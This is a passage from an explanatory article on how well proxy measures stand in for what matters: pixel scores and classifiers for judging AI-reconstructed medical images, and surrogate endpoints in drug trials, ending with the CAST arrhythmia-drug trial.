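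Suppose three scans with a lesion receive scores of 9, 7 and 4, and three scans without one receive 6, 3 and 2. The scan with the lesion scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.89. If a reconstruction erases the faintest lesion and that scan's score falls from 4 to 1, only six pairs are still in the right order. The AUROC drops to 0.67, although PSNR would hardly change.

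Programs that serve as observers in this tradition are called *model observers*. A standard one, the Hotelling observer, gives an image $g$ the score

$$t(g) = (\bar g_1 - \bar g_0)^{\top} K^{-1} g$$

where $\bar g_1$ and $\bar g_0$ are the average images with and without the lesion, and $K$ describes how the pixels vary together. It responds to the pixels where the lesion makes a difference and discounts those that vary a lot anyway. But someone has to specify what the lesion looks like and how the background varies, which Mai and colleagues suggest is why researchers who reconstruct MRI scans with deep learning haven't adopted it.

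A well-chosen task does reveal erased lesions. In *End-to-End AI-based MRI Reconstruction and Lesion Detection Pipeline*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2021) ran a program that detects meniscal tears on reconstructed knee scans. Common reconstruction methods made the tears harder to detect, which SSIM had not shown. The organizers of the 2020 competition also moved towards a task by asking six radiologists to rank the finalists on how well the images showed disease, rather than on overall image quality as the 2019 panel had done.

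Human observers also have limits. The six radiologists' rankings agreed only moderately, with a coefficient of 0.46 for scans from a quarter of the measurements and 0.39 for scans from an eighth, where 1 is full agreement. Kc, Zeng and colleagues (2026) raise a more basic objection in *sFRC for assessing hallucinations in medical image restoration*. A detection task covers only the lesion it specifies, but nobody can predict what a model will invent. For example, a program that looks for meniscal tears may perform perfectly on a scan that contains an invented bone growth.

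### A classifier that tells CT from ultrasound

Barrett's argument therefore supports a task metric only for the task it measures, and that task can be far from diagnosis. *From Redaction to Restoration* (Kline, Gaonkar and colleagues, April 2026) shows this with a system for anonymizing medical images, which often have the patient's name or record number written into the picture. The system finds such text, covers it with black boxes and fills the boxes with plausible tissue. Kline and colleagues tested it on 29,876 images to which they had added made-up names and numbers, so they knew what each image showed under the text.

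The study compared three ways of filling the boxes. Telea, an older method, spreads the surrounding pixel values inwards. The other two use Stable Diffusion 2, a general image generator, one with a prompt naming the type of scan and one without. To check whether the images were still useful, the study trained a classifier on the originals to tell MRI, CT, X-ray and ultrasound apart, then ran the classifier on the filled images.

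| Method | Type of scan (F1) | Typical pixel error in the boxes (RMSE) | SSIM in the boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telea | 0.998 | 28 | 0.96 |
| Stable Diffusion, with prompt | 0.998 | 25 | 0.83 |
| Stable Diffusion, without prompt | 0.999 | 25 | 0.83 |

The classifier's results provide almost no information about lesions, because a CT scan with its tumor painted over is still obviously a CT scan. The classifier would probably also recognize most scans with the black boxes left in, but the comparison doesn't include such scans, so it doesn't show whether filling the boxes helped even with this task.

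The other checks are more informative. The system copies all pixels outside the boxes from the original, so a lesion elsewhere in the image can't change, which is a much better safeguard than any classifier score. The boxes covered 94% of the text on average, but about 15% of what they covered wasn't text, so some real anatomy was replaced unnecessarily. The pixel measures show how closely the filled areas matched the originals, though they rank the methods differently. Telea had the highest SSIM but also the largest pixel error.

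Kline and colleagues acknowledge that the classification task may be simpler than real clinical tasks, and that a higher SSIM doesn't guarantee clinical accuracy. They suggest expert review may be necessary. But they conclude that the images support segmentation (outlining organs or tumors), which they didn't test.

In practice, nobody knows what part of the image a patient's name was covering, so whatever the model fills in is a guess. The text had already hidden any lesion there. But as with the warfarin dose, a visible gap can do less harm than a plausible replacement, because a radiologist can see that a black box is missing data, whereas invented tissue looks like a normal finding.

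### Stable diagnoses, falling pixel scores

A classifier that looks for disease is a much more relevant test. In *Evaluating the Impact of Medical Image Reconstruction on Downstream AI Fairness*, Wohlrapp, Bubeck and colleagues (2026) used one on chest X-rays from CheXpert, a collection of 224,316 images. They added noise to imitate lower doses of radiation, then restored the images with three models: a U-Net, which is a common type of image network, and two types of image generator, a GAN and a diffusion model. A classifier trained on the original X-rays then looked for 12 findings.

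The table shows the results for the U-Net. Fewer photons mean less radiation and more noise. Consolidation is lung tissue filled with fluid or other material, and a pneumothorax is air between the lung and the chest wall.

| | Original | 100,000 photons | 10,000 photons | 3,000 photons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PSNR (dB) | – | 31.6 | 30.5 | 28.9 |
| Consolidation (AUROC) | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
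| Lung lesion (AUROC) | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| Pneumothorax (AUROC) | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| Average of 12 findings (AUROC) | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.83 |

PSNR fell by 2.7 dB from the lowest noise level to the highest, meaning the squared error nearly doubled, while the average AUROC fell by 0.01. AUROC tended to fall most for the findings that were hardest to detect in the original images. The largest drop for any finding and model was 0.05.

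Wohlrapp and colleagues found a similar pattern, with exceptions, in brain scans of 501 patients with tumors. They state that the score for outlining tumors varied by no more than about 3%, but their detailed results show it falling from 0.72 on the originals to 0.67 for the U-Net at the highest speed. The AUROC for tumor type rose from 0.79 to 0.83 in one reconstruction, probably by chance, since the test set had only about 100 patients.

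Low pixel scores may reflect only harmless changes. A restored X-ray may have smoother texture or slightly different brightness, which lowers PSNR but doesn't affect a diagnosis. Wohlrapp and colleagues favor this interpretation, arguing that the classifier would have done worse if the models had removed the information needed for a diagnosis. Their argument is convincing for large, obvious findings such as consolidation.

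The other reading is that the classifier misses harmful changes. An AUROC of 0.80 for lung lesions means that it already ranks one pair in five wrongly on the originals. Suppose 80% of the lesions are large, with an AUROC of 0.875, and 20% are so small that the classifier can only guess, with an AUROC of 0.5. The overall figure is

$$0.8 \times 0.875 + 0.2 \times 0.5 = 0.80$$

If a reconstruction erased every small lesion, a fifth of the lesions would disappear, but the AUROC would still be 0.80 because the classifier already performed at chance on those scans. This is a realistic worry because the classifier worked on images of only 224 by 224 pixels, in which small lesions are hard to see.

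The average also understated how much the reconstructions affected the classifier, because it hid differences between groups of patients. The researchers tested 36 combinations of finding and reconstruction model. The gap between the classifier's error rates for men and women grew significantly in 8 of them and shrank significantly in none. Most of these shifts were small.

A study of individual lesions would separate the two interpretations. It would use X-rays of patients whose lesions had been confirmed by another method, such as CT or biopsy. Radiologists would mark every lesion they saw in the original and in the reconstruction, without knowing which version they were viewing and with enough time between the two to forget the patient. The researchers would then count the lesions that disappeared or were added, by size. If the radiologists found the same lesions in both versions while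 PSNR fell, the pixel scores would be too strict. If small lesions disappeared while the AUROC stayed the same, the classifier would be too lenient.

### How often researchers test for lesions

Studies of this kind are rare. Mai and colleagues reviewed 263 studies of brain MRI reconstruction published between 1995 and 2026 and recorded how each evaluated its images.

| What the study recorded | Studies, out of 263 |
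|---|---|
| Assessment by human readers | 57 |
| A pixel score and human readers on the same data | 18 |
| A model observer | 0 |
| A rank correlation between pixel scores and radiologists' diagnostic assessments | 0 |

The first row comes closest to counting the studies that tested whether lesions survived, but it also includes studies in which radiologists rated only image quality or artifacts. So probably fewer than 57 of the studies that the review identified tested this.

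All the counts are minimums. The reviewers assigned most categories from titles and abstracts, and found only 84 studies that used a pixel score, which they consider implausibly low. Their search terms also didn't include the names of model observers. Access may also have affected the counts. The reviewers couldn't obtain 81 papers, and among studies published since 2023, 52% of those behind journal paywalls used human readers, compared with 15% of the rest.

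Studies of generative models mentioned hallucinations most often, but they were not the ones that tested for them most often. Of the 80 such studies, 39% mentioned hallucinations or unstable results, but only 11% used human readers. None of the 17 studies of self-supervised methods, which learn without labelled examples, used readers.

Part of the reason is a lack of suitable data. The studies named 11 public datasets, none of which was designed to cover acute stroke or bleeding in the brain. Researchers can't test whether a model erases fresh strokes by using scans that contain none. Some of the datasets include brain tumors, but these are mostly large and easy to see, so a model that preserves them might still erase a small stroke.

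In one study in the review, two radiologists compared a two-minute brain scan with a ten-minute one in 66 examinations. They reached the same main diagnosis in 65 of them and rated the scans' overall diagnostic quality about equally. In the remaining case, a tiny spot that might have been a recent stroke was harder to see on the fast scan, possibly in part because that scan used thicker slices. A single case can't show how often this happens, but the overall ratings alone would not have revealed it.

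### Searching for hallucinations directly

A different approach is to search the whole image for places where the model went wrong, without choosing a lesion in advance. Kc and colleagues, who work at the US Food and Drug Administration, developed a method for this called sFRC (scanning Fourier ring correlation). It compares a reconstruction with the image from the full data:

1. Cut both images into small patches at the same positions, for example 64 by 64 pixels.
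2. Split each patch into its spatial frequencies and group these into rings, from coarse shapes to fine detail.
3. For each ring, calculate how well the two patches match.
4. Find the frequency at which the match first falls below a set level, such as 0.5.
5. Flag the patch if this happens at too low a frequency, which means that the patches already differ in fairly coarse structures.

With $\hat f_1$ and $\hat f_2$ for the frequency content of the two patches and $^*$ for the complex conjugate, the match in ring $q_i$ is

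$$\text{FRC}(q_i) = \frac{\sum_{q \in q_i}\hat f_1(q)\,\hat f_2^{*}(q)}{\sqrt{\sum_{q \in q_i}|\hat f_1(q)|^2\;\sum_{q \in q_i}|\hat f_2(q)|^2}}$$

The patches have to be small so that a local error doesn't disappear in the average, as it does with PSNR. To set the cutoff in step 5, the researchers marked known hallucinations in a few images and chose a value just high enough to flag them, then lowered it slightly for one of the tests.

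In that test, two models enlarged low-resolution CT images of one patient to four times their size. In one hallucination, a single loop of bowel became two. On images sharper than those used in training, the newer model had better PSNR (36.1 versus 33.7 dB) and SSIM, but sFRC flagged 901 of its 12,032 patches, compared with 787 for the older model. A developer who relied on pixel scores would have chosen the newer model without knowing that more of its patches were flagged.

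The higher count doesn't prove that the newer model invented more. Kc and colleagues say that some of the additional flags may be false alarms, and they give no false alarm rate. They also set the cutoff using five images from the same patient they tested the method on. sFRC missed some visible hallucinations, though it often caught them in neighboring slices of the same scan.

A flag also doesn't distinguish between an invention and ordinary blur. In a test on four brain scans reconstructed from a third of the measurements, sFRC flagged 60 of 196 patches without a U-Net and 43 with one. The U-Net therefore brought the images closer to the originals overall, but a medical officer who reviewed the flagged patches found that it had also thickened gray matter and removed a small groove. A person or a detection task still has to determine whether such changes matter for a given diagnosis.

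sFRC also needs the image from the full data. Developers have that when they test a model, but a hospital that uses the model to shorten its scans never collects it.

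## How medicine validates a surrogate endpoint

In drug trials, too, the measurement that matters most often takes too long to obtain. The *true endpoint* may be whether a patient is alive in ten years, but doctors and regulators have to decide about a drug long before then. They therefore often rely on a surrogate endpoint, which is available sooner.

*Surrogate endpoints* (Ellenberg, 1993) points out that lowering a patient's blood pressure brings no immediate benefit. But large trials have shown that drugs that lower blood pressure also reduce heart attacks and strokes, so the makers of a new blood pressure drug only have to show that it lowers blood pressure.

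A surrogate endpoint can make a trial much shorter. *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* (Buyse, Saad and colleagues, 2022) gives figures for women treated for an early form of breast cancer. It took about 13 years for 20% of the women to die, but only about 6 years for 20% to have either died or had the cancer return. A trial that counts returning cancers as well as deaths could therefore finish in about half the time.

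A surrogate is useful only if it leads to the right conclusion about the true endpoint, and correlation doesn't guarantee that. *Surrogate endpoints in clinical trials* (Prentice, 1989) gave the first formal definition of a surrogate and used smoking as an example. Smoking is closely correlated with lung cancer, and researchers comparing two educational programs to prevent lung cancer could reasonably use participants' smoking as a surrogate. In a trial of a pill to prevent lung cancer in smokers, the correlation is the same, but smoking is useless as a surrogate because the pill could work without anyone smoking less.

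### Prentice's definition and criteria

Write $Z$ for the treatment (0 for the old one, 1 for the new one), $S$ for the surrogate and $T$ for the true endpoint. Prentice defines a surrogate as a measurement for which a test of "the treatment has no effect on $S$" is also a valid test of "the treatment has no effect on $T$". With $f$ for a probability distribution, this means

$$f(S \mid Z) = f(S) \iff f(T \mid Z) = f(T)$$

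The left side means that $S$ has the same distribution in both treatment groups, and the right side means the same for $T$. The definition covers only whether there is an effect, not how large it is. It also makes a surrogate specific to the treatments being compared. Blood pressure may be a good surrogate for heart disease in a comparison of two blood pressure drugs, but probably not in a comparison of two cholesterol drugs.

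Checking the definition directly would take many trials that measured both endpoints. Statisticians therefore use conditions that they can examine in a single trial. Buyse, Molenberghs and colleagues (2000), in *The validation of surrogate endpoints in meta-analyses of randomized experiments*, list four:

| Condition | In symbols |
|---|---|
| The treatment affects the surrogate | $f(S \mid Z) \neq f(S)$ |
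| The treatment affects the true endpoint | $f(T \mid Z) \neq f(T)$ |
| The surrogate predicts the true endpoint | $f(T \mid S) \neq f(T)$ |
| Once the surrogate is known, the true endpoint doesn't depend on the treatment | $f(T \mid S, Z) = f(T \mid S)$ |

Any sensible surrogate predicts the true endpoint. The last condition, the *Prentice criterion*, is much harder to meet. To see why, take an invented trial of two cancer drugs in which $S$ is whether the tumor disappears and $T$ is whether the patient dies within two years. The death rate under each drug is

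$$P(T \mid Z) = \sum_{s} P(T \mid S = s, Z)\,P(S = s \mid Z)$$

The drug appears in both factors on the right-hand side. It can change how many patients die among those with the same tumor result, which is the first factor, and how many tumors disappear, which is the second. The Prentice criterion is met only if the drug does not change the first factor.

| | Old drug | New drug, criterion holds | New drug with toxic side effects |
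|---|---|---|---|
| Tumor disappears | 30% | 50% | 50% |
| Deaths among patients whose tumor disappears | 20% | 20% | 28% |
| Deaths among the others | 60% | 60% | 68% |
| Deaths overall | 48% | 40% | 48% |

In the last column, the new drug clears far more tumors, and patients whose tumors disappear still do much better than the others. Yet the drug saves no lives overall, because its side effects kill as many patients as the extra tumor responses save.

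The criterion therefore requires that the treatment affect the true endpoint only through the surrogate. Toxic side effects can violate this requirement. Prentice also gives the example of a drug that may shrink more tumors without clearing them, which could prolong the lives of patients who are counted as failures under the surrogate.

Redefining the surrogate can help but may create a new problem. Breast cancer screening aims to prevent deaths, and researchers wanted to count diagnoses of advanced cancer instead of deaths. For the criterion to hold, the definition of "advanced" has to be broad enough that the remaining cancers cause almost no deaths. It also has to be narrow enough that, after an advanced diagnosis, women who had been screened die at the same rate as women who hadn't. Broadening the definition helps meet the first requirement but makes the second harder to meet.

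Prentice was "somewhat pessimistic" about how often surrogates would pass validation. In one large American prevention trial, men in the treated group improved their blood pressure, cholesterol and smoking habits compared with the control group, but the expected difference in deaths from heart disease didn't appear.

### Perfect correlation with the wrong answer

Even a perfect correlation with the true endpoint doesn't make up for a surrogate's failure to meet the criterion. *A perfect correlate does not a surrogate make* (Baker and Kramer, 2003) shows this with a simple diagram. The surrogate is on the horizontal axis and the true endpoint is on the vertical axis. Each treatment group has its own straight line through the origin, and every patient lies exactly on their group's line.

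The diagram has no numbers, so suppose that $S$ is the level of a blood marker and $T$ is the number of days a patient is ill. In the control group $T = S$, and in the treated group $T = 2S$. With three patients in each group, the results could look like this:

| | Control: marker | Control: days ill | Treated: marker | Treated: days ill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First patient | 4 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Second patient | 6 | 6 | 4 | 8 |
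| Third patient | 8 | 8 | 6 | 12 |
| Average | 6 | 6 | 4 | 8 |

Within each group, the correlation between the marker and the length of illness is exactly 1, so a lower marker goes with a shorter illness. The treatment lowers the average marker from 6 to 4, but the treated patients are ill for an average of 8 days instead of 6.

On this diagram, the Prentice criterion means that the two lines coincide. If the treated patients had been on the control line, an average marker of 4 would have meant 4 days of illness, and researchers would have reached the right answer from the marker. They could also do so with lines of different slopes if they knew both slopes. In practice, they rarely know the slope for a new treatment, because each earlier study tested a somewhat different treatment.

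Slopes can differ when the surrogate combines harmless and dangerous cases. For example, most colorectal cancers are thought to start as adenomas, small growths in the bowel, but many adenomas never become cancer. Let $\omega$ be the share of people with an adenoma, $\pi$ the share of adenomas that are dangerous, and $\varphi$ the chance that a dangerous one turns into cancer. If every colorectal cancer starts this way, the share of people who get cancer is

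$$P(\text{cancer}) = \omega\,\pi\,\varphi$$

Suppose that 40% of a control group have an adenoma, 10% of these are dangerous, and half of the dangerous ones become cancer. Then 2% of the group get cancer. Now suppose a drug prevents only harmless adenomas, so that 20% of the treated group have an adenoma and 20% of these are dangerous. If half of the dangerous ones still become cancer, 2% of the group still get cancer, although the drug has halved the number of people with adenomas. If the drug also causes three quarters of the dangerous adenomas to become cancer, instead of half, the share rises to 3%. Baker and Kramer used this reasoning to object to conclusions from two trials in which aspirin reduced adenomas. The trials didn't show that aspirin prevents cancer, even if all colorectal cancers begin as adenomas.

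A trial tested whether the drug finasteride could prevent prostate cancer. Fewer men on the drug got prostate cancer, but a larger share of their cancers were high-grade, the kind that is more often fatal. The number of cancers alone therefore couldn't show whether the drug would reduce deaths.

### The proportion of the treatment effect explained

To confirm that a surrogate meets the Prentice criterion, researchers would have to show that the treatment has no remaining effect on $T$ once they account for $S$. A significance test can't show this, because a nonsignificant result may only mean that the trial was too small to detect the remaining effect.

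Freedman, Graubard and Schatzkin (1992), in *Statistical validation of intermediate endpoints for chronic diseases*, proposed estimating how much of the effect the surrogate accounts for. Let $\beta$ be the treatment's effect on the true endpoint, and $\beta_S$ the effect that remains after adjusting for the surrogate, which roughly means comparing patients with the same value of $S$. The *proportion explained* is

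$$PE = 1 - \frac{\beta_S}{\beta}$$

If the Prentice criterion holds, $\beta_S$ is 0 and the proportion is 1.

They tried this on a trial of cholestyramine, a cholesterol-lowering drug, in 3,806 middle-aged men with high cholesterol. Over an average of 7.4 years, 8.8% of the men on placebo and 6.9% of those on the drug had a heart attack or died of heart disease. On the logarithmic scale of the analysis, the drug's effect was −0.261. After adjustment for cholesterol levels one year into the trial, it was −0.131, so

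$$PE = 1 - \frac{-0.131}{-0.261} \approx 0.50$$

Lower cholesterol seemed to explain half of the benefit. But the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.07 to 5.91, or from 7% to 591%.

The estimate is imprecise because it divides one uncertain number by another. The drug's overall effect was only about twice its standard error, a measure of how much an estimate varies by chance. Freedman and colleagues calculated the chance that a trial would show that a surrogate explains at least half of an effect when it really explains all of it. If the effect is two standard errors, the chance is between 21% and 39%, depending on how closely the adjusted and unadjusted estimates are correlated. At four standard errors, it is between 64% and 92%. Researchers usually plan a trial to detect an effect of about three standard errors, so most trials are too small to show this reliably.

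The proportion explained isn't really a proportion, either, because it can be negative or greater than 1. In a comparison of two drug combinations for ovarian cancer, Buyse and colleagues (2000) calculated a value of 1.34. It exceeded 1 because the estimated effect on survival changed direction after they adjusted for the time until the cancer progressed. In a trial of a treatment for age-related vision loss, the interval ran from −0.19 to 1.41. If a treatment has no effect on the true endpoint, the proportion is undefined, because the formula divides by that effect.

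Adjusting for the surrogate also undermines the main advantage of a randomized trial, which is that the groups are alike at the start. Suppose one drug clears most tumors and another clears only the ones that are easiest to treat. Patients whose tumors disappeared on the weaker drug will tend to have started with milder disease. Comparing them with patients whose tumors disappeared on the stronger drug therefore mixes the effects of the drugs with differences between the patients. Gilbert and Hudgens explain in *Evaluating Causal Effect Predictiveness of Candidate Surrogate Endpoints* that this bias also affects tests of the Prentice criterion.

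Some researchers favor comparing patients whose surrogate would have had the same value under either treatment. This comparison is fair, but each patient receives only one treatment, so researchers have to predict what the surrogate would have been under the other.

### Two levels of association

Buyse and colleagues (2000) approached the problem differently. They asked how well a treatment's effect on the surrogate predicts its effect on the true endpoint, and used data from many trials to find out. For patient $j$ in trial $i$, they wrote

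$$S_{ij} = \mu_{Si} + \alpha_i Z_{ij} + \varepsilon_{Sij}$$

$$T_{ij} = \mu_{Ti} + \beta_i Z_{ij} + \varepsilon_{Tij}$$

The $\mu$ terms are the averages in the control group of trial $i$. The treatment changes the surrogate by $\alpha_i$ and the true endpoint by $\beta_i$. The $\varepsilon$ terms are the remaining differences between individual patients.

*Individual-level association* is the squared correlation between the two $\varepsilon$ terms. It is high if a patient who does better than average on the surrogate also tends to do better on the true endpoint, compared with others in the same trial and treatment group. *Trial-level association* is the squared correlation between the effects $\alpha_i$ and $\beta_i$ across trials. In its simpler form, it is

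$$R^2_{\text{trial}} = \frac{d_{ab}^2}{d_{aa}\,d_{bb}}$$

where $d_{aa}$ and $d_{bb}$ measure how much the two effects vary between trials, and $d_{ab}$ measures how much they vary together. A value of 1 means that researchers could predict the effect on the true endpoint exactly from the effect on the surrogate, and 0 means that a linear prediction would be no help.

Four invented trials show what the measure captures. Each tests a different drug against a placebo and measures two markers.

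| Trial | Months of life gained | Improvement in marker A | Improvement in marker B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10 | 20 |
| 2 | 2 | 10 | 10 |
| 3 | 3 | 20 | 10 |
| 4 | 4 | 20 | 20 |
| $R^2_{\text{trial}}$ | | 0.80 | 0 |

Every drug improved both markers and prolonged life, so either marker might have looked like a good surrogate in a single trial. Only a comparison across trials shows that larger improvements in marker A go with larger gains in survival, while improvements in marker B do not predict the size of the gain.

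For ovarian cancer, Buyse and colleagues had data from only four trials, which was too few, so they treated each hospital in the two larger trials as a separate small trial. This gave them 50 units. Time to progression was a good surrogate for survival, with an $R^2$ of 0.89 at the individual level and 0.94 at the trial level. Using this surrogate wouldn't have saved much time, though, because most patients died within a year of progression.

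In the trial on vision loss, the surrogate was the change in eyesight after six months, and the true endpoint was the change after a year. Although these are the same measurement taken six months apart, $R^2$ was only 0.48 at the individual level and 0.69 at the trial level. The researchers concluded that the earlier measurement wasn't a reliable surrogate.

### Two surrogates in breast cancer

A surrogate can be good at one level and poor at the other. Some patients with breast cancer receive drugs before surgery to shrink the tumor. If a pathologist finds no invasive cancer left in the tissue the surgeon removes, the patient has had a *pathological complete response*. Researchers hoped to use this response as a surrogate for event-free survival, roughly the time until the cancer progresses or returns or the patient dies.

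Buyse and colleagues (2022) compare it with a surrogate used in trials of drugs given after surgery for HER2-positive breast cancer, in which the tumor has too much of a protein that makes cells grow. The surrogate is disease-free survival, the time until the cancer returns or the patient dies, and the true endpoint is overall survival.

| | Complete response | Disease-free survival |
|---|---|---|
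| True endpoint | Event-free survival | Overall survival |
| Trials | 12 | 8 |
| Patients | 11,955 | 21,480 |
| Individual level | Hazard ratio 0.44 | Correlation 0.90 |
| Trial level, $R^2$ (95% interval) | 0.03 (0.00 to 0.25) | 0.85 (0.67 to 1.00) |

The hazard ratio of 0.44 means that, at any given time, patients with a complete response had events at less than half the rate of the other patients. A patient's response is therefore very informative about her own outlook. But across the 12 trials, a treatment's effect on the response rate barely predicted its effect on event-free survival.

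Disease-free survival agreed closely with overall survival at both levels. They agree partly because a death counts as an event in both endpoints. The figure of 0.85 also leaves out one trial whose results didn't fit the pattern. Even so, a new drug of the same kind that delays the return of the cancer will very probably also prolong life.

There are several ways in which a response could predict a patient's outcome without treatment effects on the response predicting effects on the outcome. One is that both depend on how aggressive the cancer was to begin with. Suppose half the patients have slow tumors and half have aggressive ones:

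| | Complete response | Cancer returns |
|---|---|---|
| Slow tumors | 50% | 10% |
| Aggressive tumors | 10% | 50% |

Suppose also that, among patients with the same kind of tumor, those with a complete response relapse as often as those without. Across both kinds of tumor, the cancer still returns in only 17% of patients with a complete response, compared with 36% of the others, because most patients who respond have slow tumors. A new drug that raised the response rates to 80% and 40% would double the overall rate from 30% to 60%, but the cancer would return in 30% of patients, as before.

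Doctors also act on the surrogate. If a patient has no complete response, her doctor may prescribe stronger treatment after surgery. More patients on the drug with the lower response rate then receive the stronger treatment, which can cancel out the difference in survival. Buyse and colleagues consider this arguably the most important explanation. It can reduce the trial-level association to nothing even if the response itself prolongs life. Treatments can also affect survival directly, for example through fatal side effects, as in the invented trial above.

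Critics of the analysis of complete responses noted that it included only 12 trials, compared very different treatments and combined several types of breast cancer. These are fair reasons to doubt that the true $R^2$ is as low as 0.03. But some also argued that the strong individual-level association was enough to accept the response as a surrogate. The example with slow and aggressive tumors shows why that doesn't follow.

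The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regards the response as "reasonably likely" to predict long-term outcomes. It accepts the response for accelerated approval but requires evidence on those outcomes before it grants full approval.

### Objections to the criteria

Many statisticians consider the Prentice criterion too strict, since few surrogates could capture a treatment's entire effect. One of its four conditions also requires the treatment to have a demonstrable effect on the true endpoint, but once researchers have demonstrated that, they no longer need a surrogate for that treatment. In the ovarian cancer trials, the effect on survival just missed statistical significance ($P = 0.08$), so the surrogate formally failed. MacCormick, Czanner and Faragher (2015), in *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease*, add that testing the criterion can show that a surrogate is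 poor but never prove that one is good. A 2024 guideline for trial protocols, *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial protocols (SPIRIT-Surrogate)*, calls the criteria "conceptually important but of limited usefulness in practice".

The two-level approach avoids these difficulties but needs individual patient results from many trials that measured both endpoints. The treatment effects must also differ enough between trials for a pattern to appear. In simulations with small differences between trials, Buyse and colleagues could fit their full model in 98% of attempts with 50 trials, but in only 44% with 10. There may not be enough suitable trials for a new surrogate or one for a rare disease.

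It is also unclear how high $R^2$ should be. *Informed decision‐making* (Weir and Taylor, 2022) reports that IQWiG, Germany's institute for assessing medical treatments, rates a surrogate as highly reliable if the lower end of the confidence interval for $R^2$ is at least 0.72, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.85. Disease-free survival in HER2-positive breast cancer falls just short, because its interval starts at 0.67. The European Union also asks for a correlation of at least 0.85 in its joint assessments of new treatments. *EU Joint Clinical Assessment* warns that some treatments, particularly those for rare diseases, may never meet such a threshold.

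An alternative is the *surrogate threshold effect*, the smallest effect on the surrogate from which researchers can confidently predict some benefit on the true endpoint. Suppose earlier trials suggest that each month's delay in a cancer's progression adds half a month of life, and that predictions for a new trial are accurate to within two months. A delay of three months then predicts a gain of 1.5 months, but the real effect could be anywhere from a loss of half a month to a gain of 3.5 months. The delay has to exceed four months for the whole range to be above zero. A regulator can compare this threshold with the effect a new drug had on the surrogate, which makes it more useful than $R^2$ alone.

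Even a good $R^2$ describes only past trials. For advanced colorectal cancer, 10 trials gave an $R^2$ of 0.98 between effects on the time until progression or death and effects on survival. At the time, patients whose cancer had progressed had few other drugs to try. More drugs later became available, which changed what happened to patients after progression, and a later analysis of 22 trials gave an $R^2$ of 0.46 for the same surrogate.

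A new kind of treatment poses the same risk. Statins lower cholesterol and reduce heart attacks. Hormone replacement therapy also lowers cholesterol, but it turned out to increase heart attacks. Buyse and colleagues describe applying an established relation to a new treatment as a "leap of faith" that rests mainly on biology. This is less risky if the new drug works in the same way as the old ones, though it could still have a new side effect. Neither a high $R^2$ nor the Prentice criteria can rule out the *surrogate paradox*, in which a treatment improves a surrogate associated with better outcomes, yet makes outcomes worse.

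### What regulators accept in practice

Weir and Taylor describe a ranking of the evidence for a surrogate. Biological plausibility is the weakest, a correlation between the surrogate and the final outcome across patients is better, and a link between treatment effects on the two in randomized trials is the best. In a review of 73 agencies that assess which treatments are worth paying for, only 29 had methods guidance that mentioned surrogates, and only a handful had detailed criteria for accepting them, including IQWiG and NICE, which advises Britain's National Health Service. Technical guidance for NICE states that a correlation across patients is not sufficient on its own.

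Drug regulators have often accepted weaker evidence for a surrogate. A survey of FDA cancer drug approvals between 1992 and 2019 found 194 that relied on surrogates. For 61% of them, it found no documented correlation between the surrogate and deaths, and for another 16% the correlation was 0.7 or lower. The correlation was consistently at least 0.85 for only 5%.

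## When surrogate endpoints misled medicine

In the 1980s, doctors widely prescribed heart drugs that were approved in the United States because they reduced a surrogate, the number of *ventricular extra beats*. In these beats, one of the heart's main pumping chambers contracts before it has had time to fill. A later trial showed that two of the drugs more than doubled patients' death rate.

*How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?* (Leefmann, 2021) recounts why the case for suppressing extra heartbeats after a heart attack looked strong. A heart attack often damages the heart's muscle and electrical system, which can cause extra beats. These can turn into ventricular fibrillation, in which the heart quivers instead of pumping, and without an electric shock the patient soon dies. Large population studies had linked irregular heartbeats to between 25% and 50% of sudden cardiac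 deaths. Several drugs reduced the extra beats, so doctors expected them to prevent deaths.

### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

Some drugs for irregular heartbeats, such as beta blockers, did reduce deaths after a heart attack. But *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST)*, a description by the trial's sponsor, explains that nobody knew whether they did so by suppressing extra beats or in some other way. After a pilot study with 500 patients, the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute started the full trial in 1987. The researchers proceeded in four steps:

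1. They recorded the heartbeats of people who had survived a heart attack for at least 18 hours. They chose patients who had six or more extra beats an hour, few or no symptoms from them, and a reduced pumping capacity.
2. They openly gave these patients encainide, flecainide or moricizine.
3. They kept only patients who tolerated a drug that removed at least 80% of their extra beats and at least 90% of their short runs of rapid beats.
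4. They randomly assigned these patients to the drug that had worked for them or to a placebo.

By the end of March 1989, 1,727 of 2,309 patients (75%) had passed the third step, according to the trial's *Preliminary report* (1989). The drugs had therefore improved the surrogate in every randomized patient. If suppressing extra beats saved lives, it should have done so in these patients.

The trial's safety board reviewed the results in April 1989. According to the editorial *Consequences of the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*, the results surprised the board. Among patients on encainide or flecainide, 56 of 730 had died, compared with 22 of 725 on placebo, and the researchers stopped that part of the trial. Journal Watch, a digest of medical research, gives the final count as 63 deaths among 755 patients on the drugs and 26 among 743 on placebo, after an average of ten months.

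| Cause of death | Encainide or flecainide (755 patients) | Placebo (743 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Irregular heartbeat | 43 | 16 |
| Other heart problems | 17 | 5 |
| Not related to the heart | 3 | 5 |
| Total | 63 (8.3%) | 26 (3.5%) |

There was roughly one extra death for every 21 patients who took the drugs. Other measurements did not reveal this harm, because fainting, heart failure, new nonfatal heart attacks and the need for a pacemaker were about equally common in patients who took the drugs and those who did not.

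The suppression of extra beats may have worn off, but this can't explain the deaths, so it is no defense of the surrogate. The researchers confirmed the suppression before they randomized the patients, and wrote only that the drugs may be effective "initially". But the placebo patients had stopped taking the drugs that suppressed their extra beats, so patients whose drug merely stopped working should have done no worse than the placebo patients.

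Moricizine didn't save lives either. *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1992) describes a second trial of the drug, CAST-II. The researchers enrolled patients at higher risk of serious irregular heartbeats than in the first trial, allowed a higher dose and included a placebo group from the first dose. More patients died of heart problems in their first two weeks on moricizine than on placebo, and the researchers stopped this trial early as well. The original trial had no placebo group while patients were first trying the drugs, so it couldn't have shown extra deaths at that stage.

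### How suppression became an accepted endpoint

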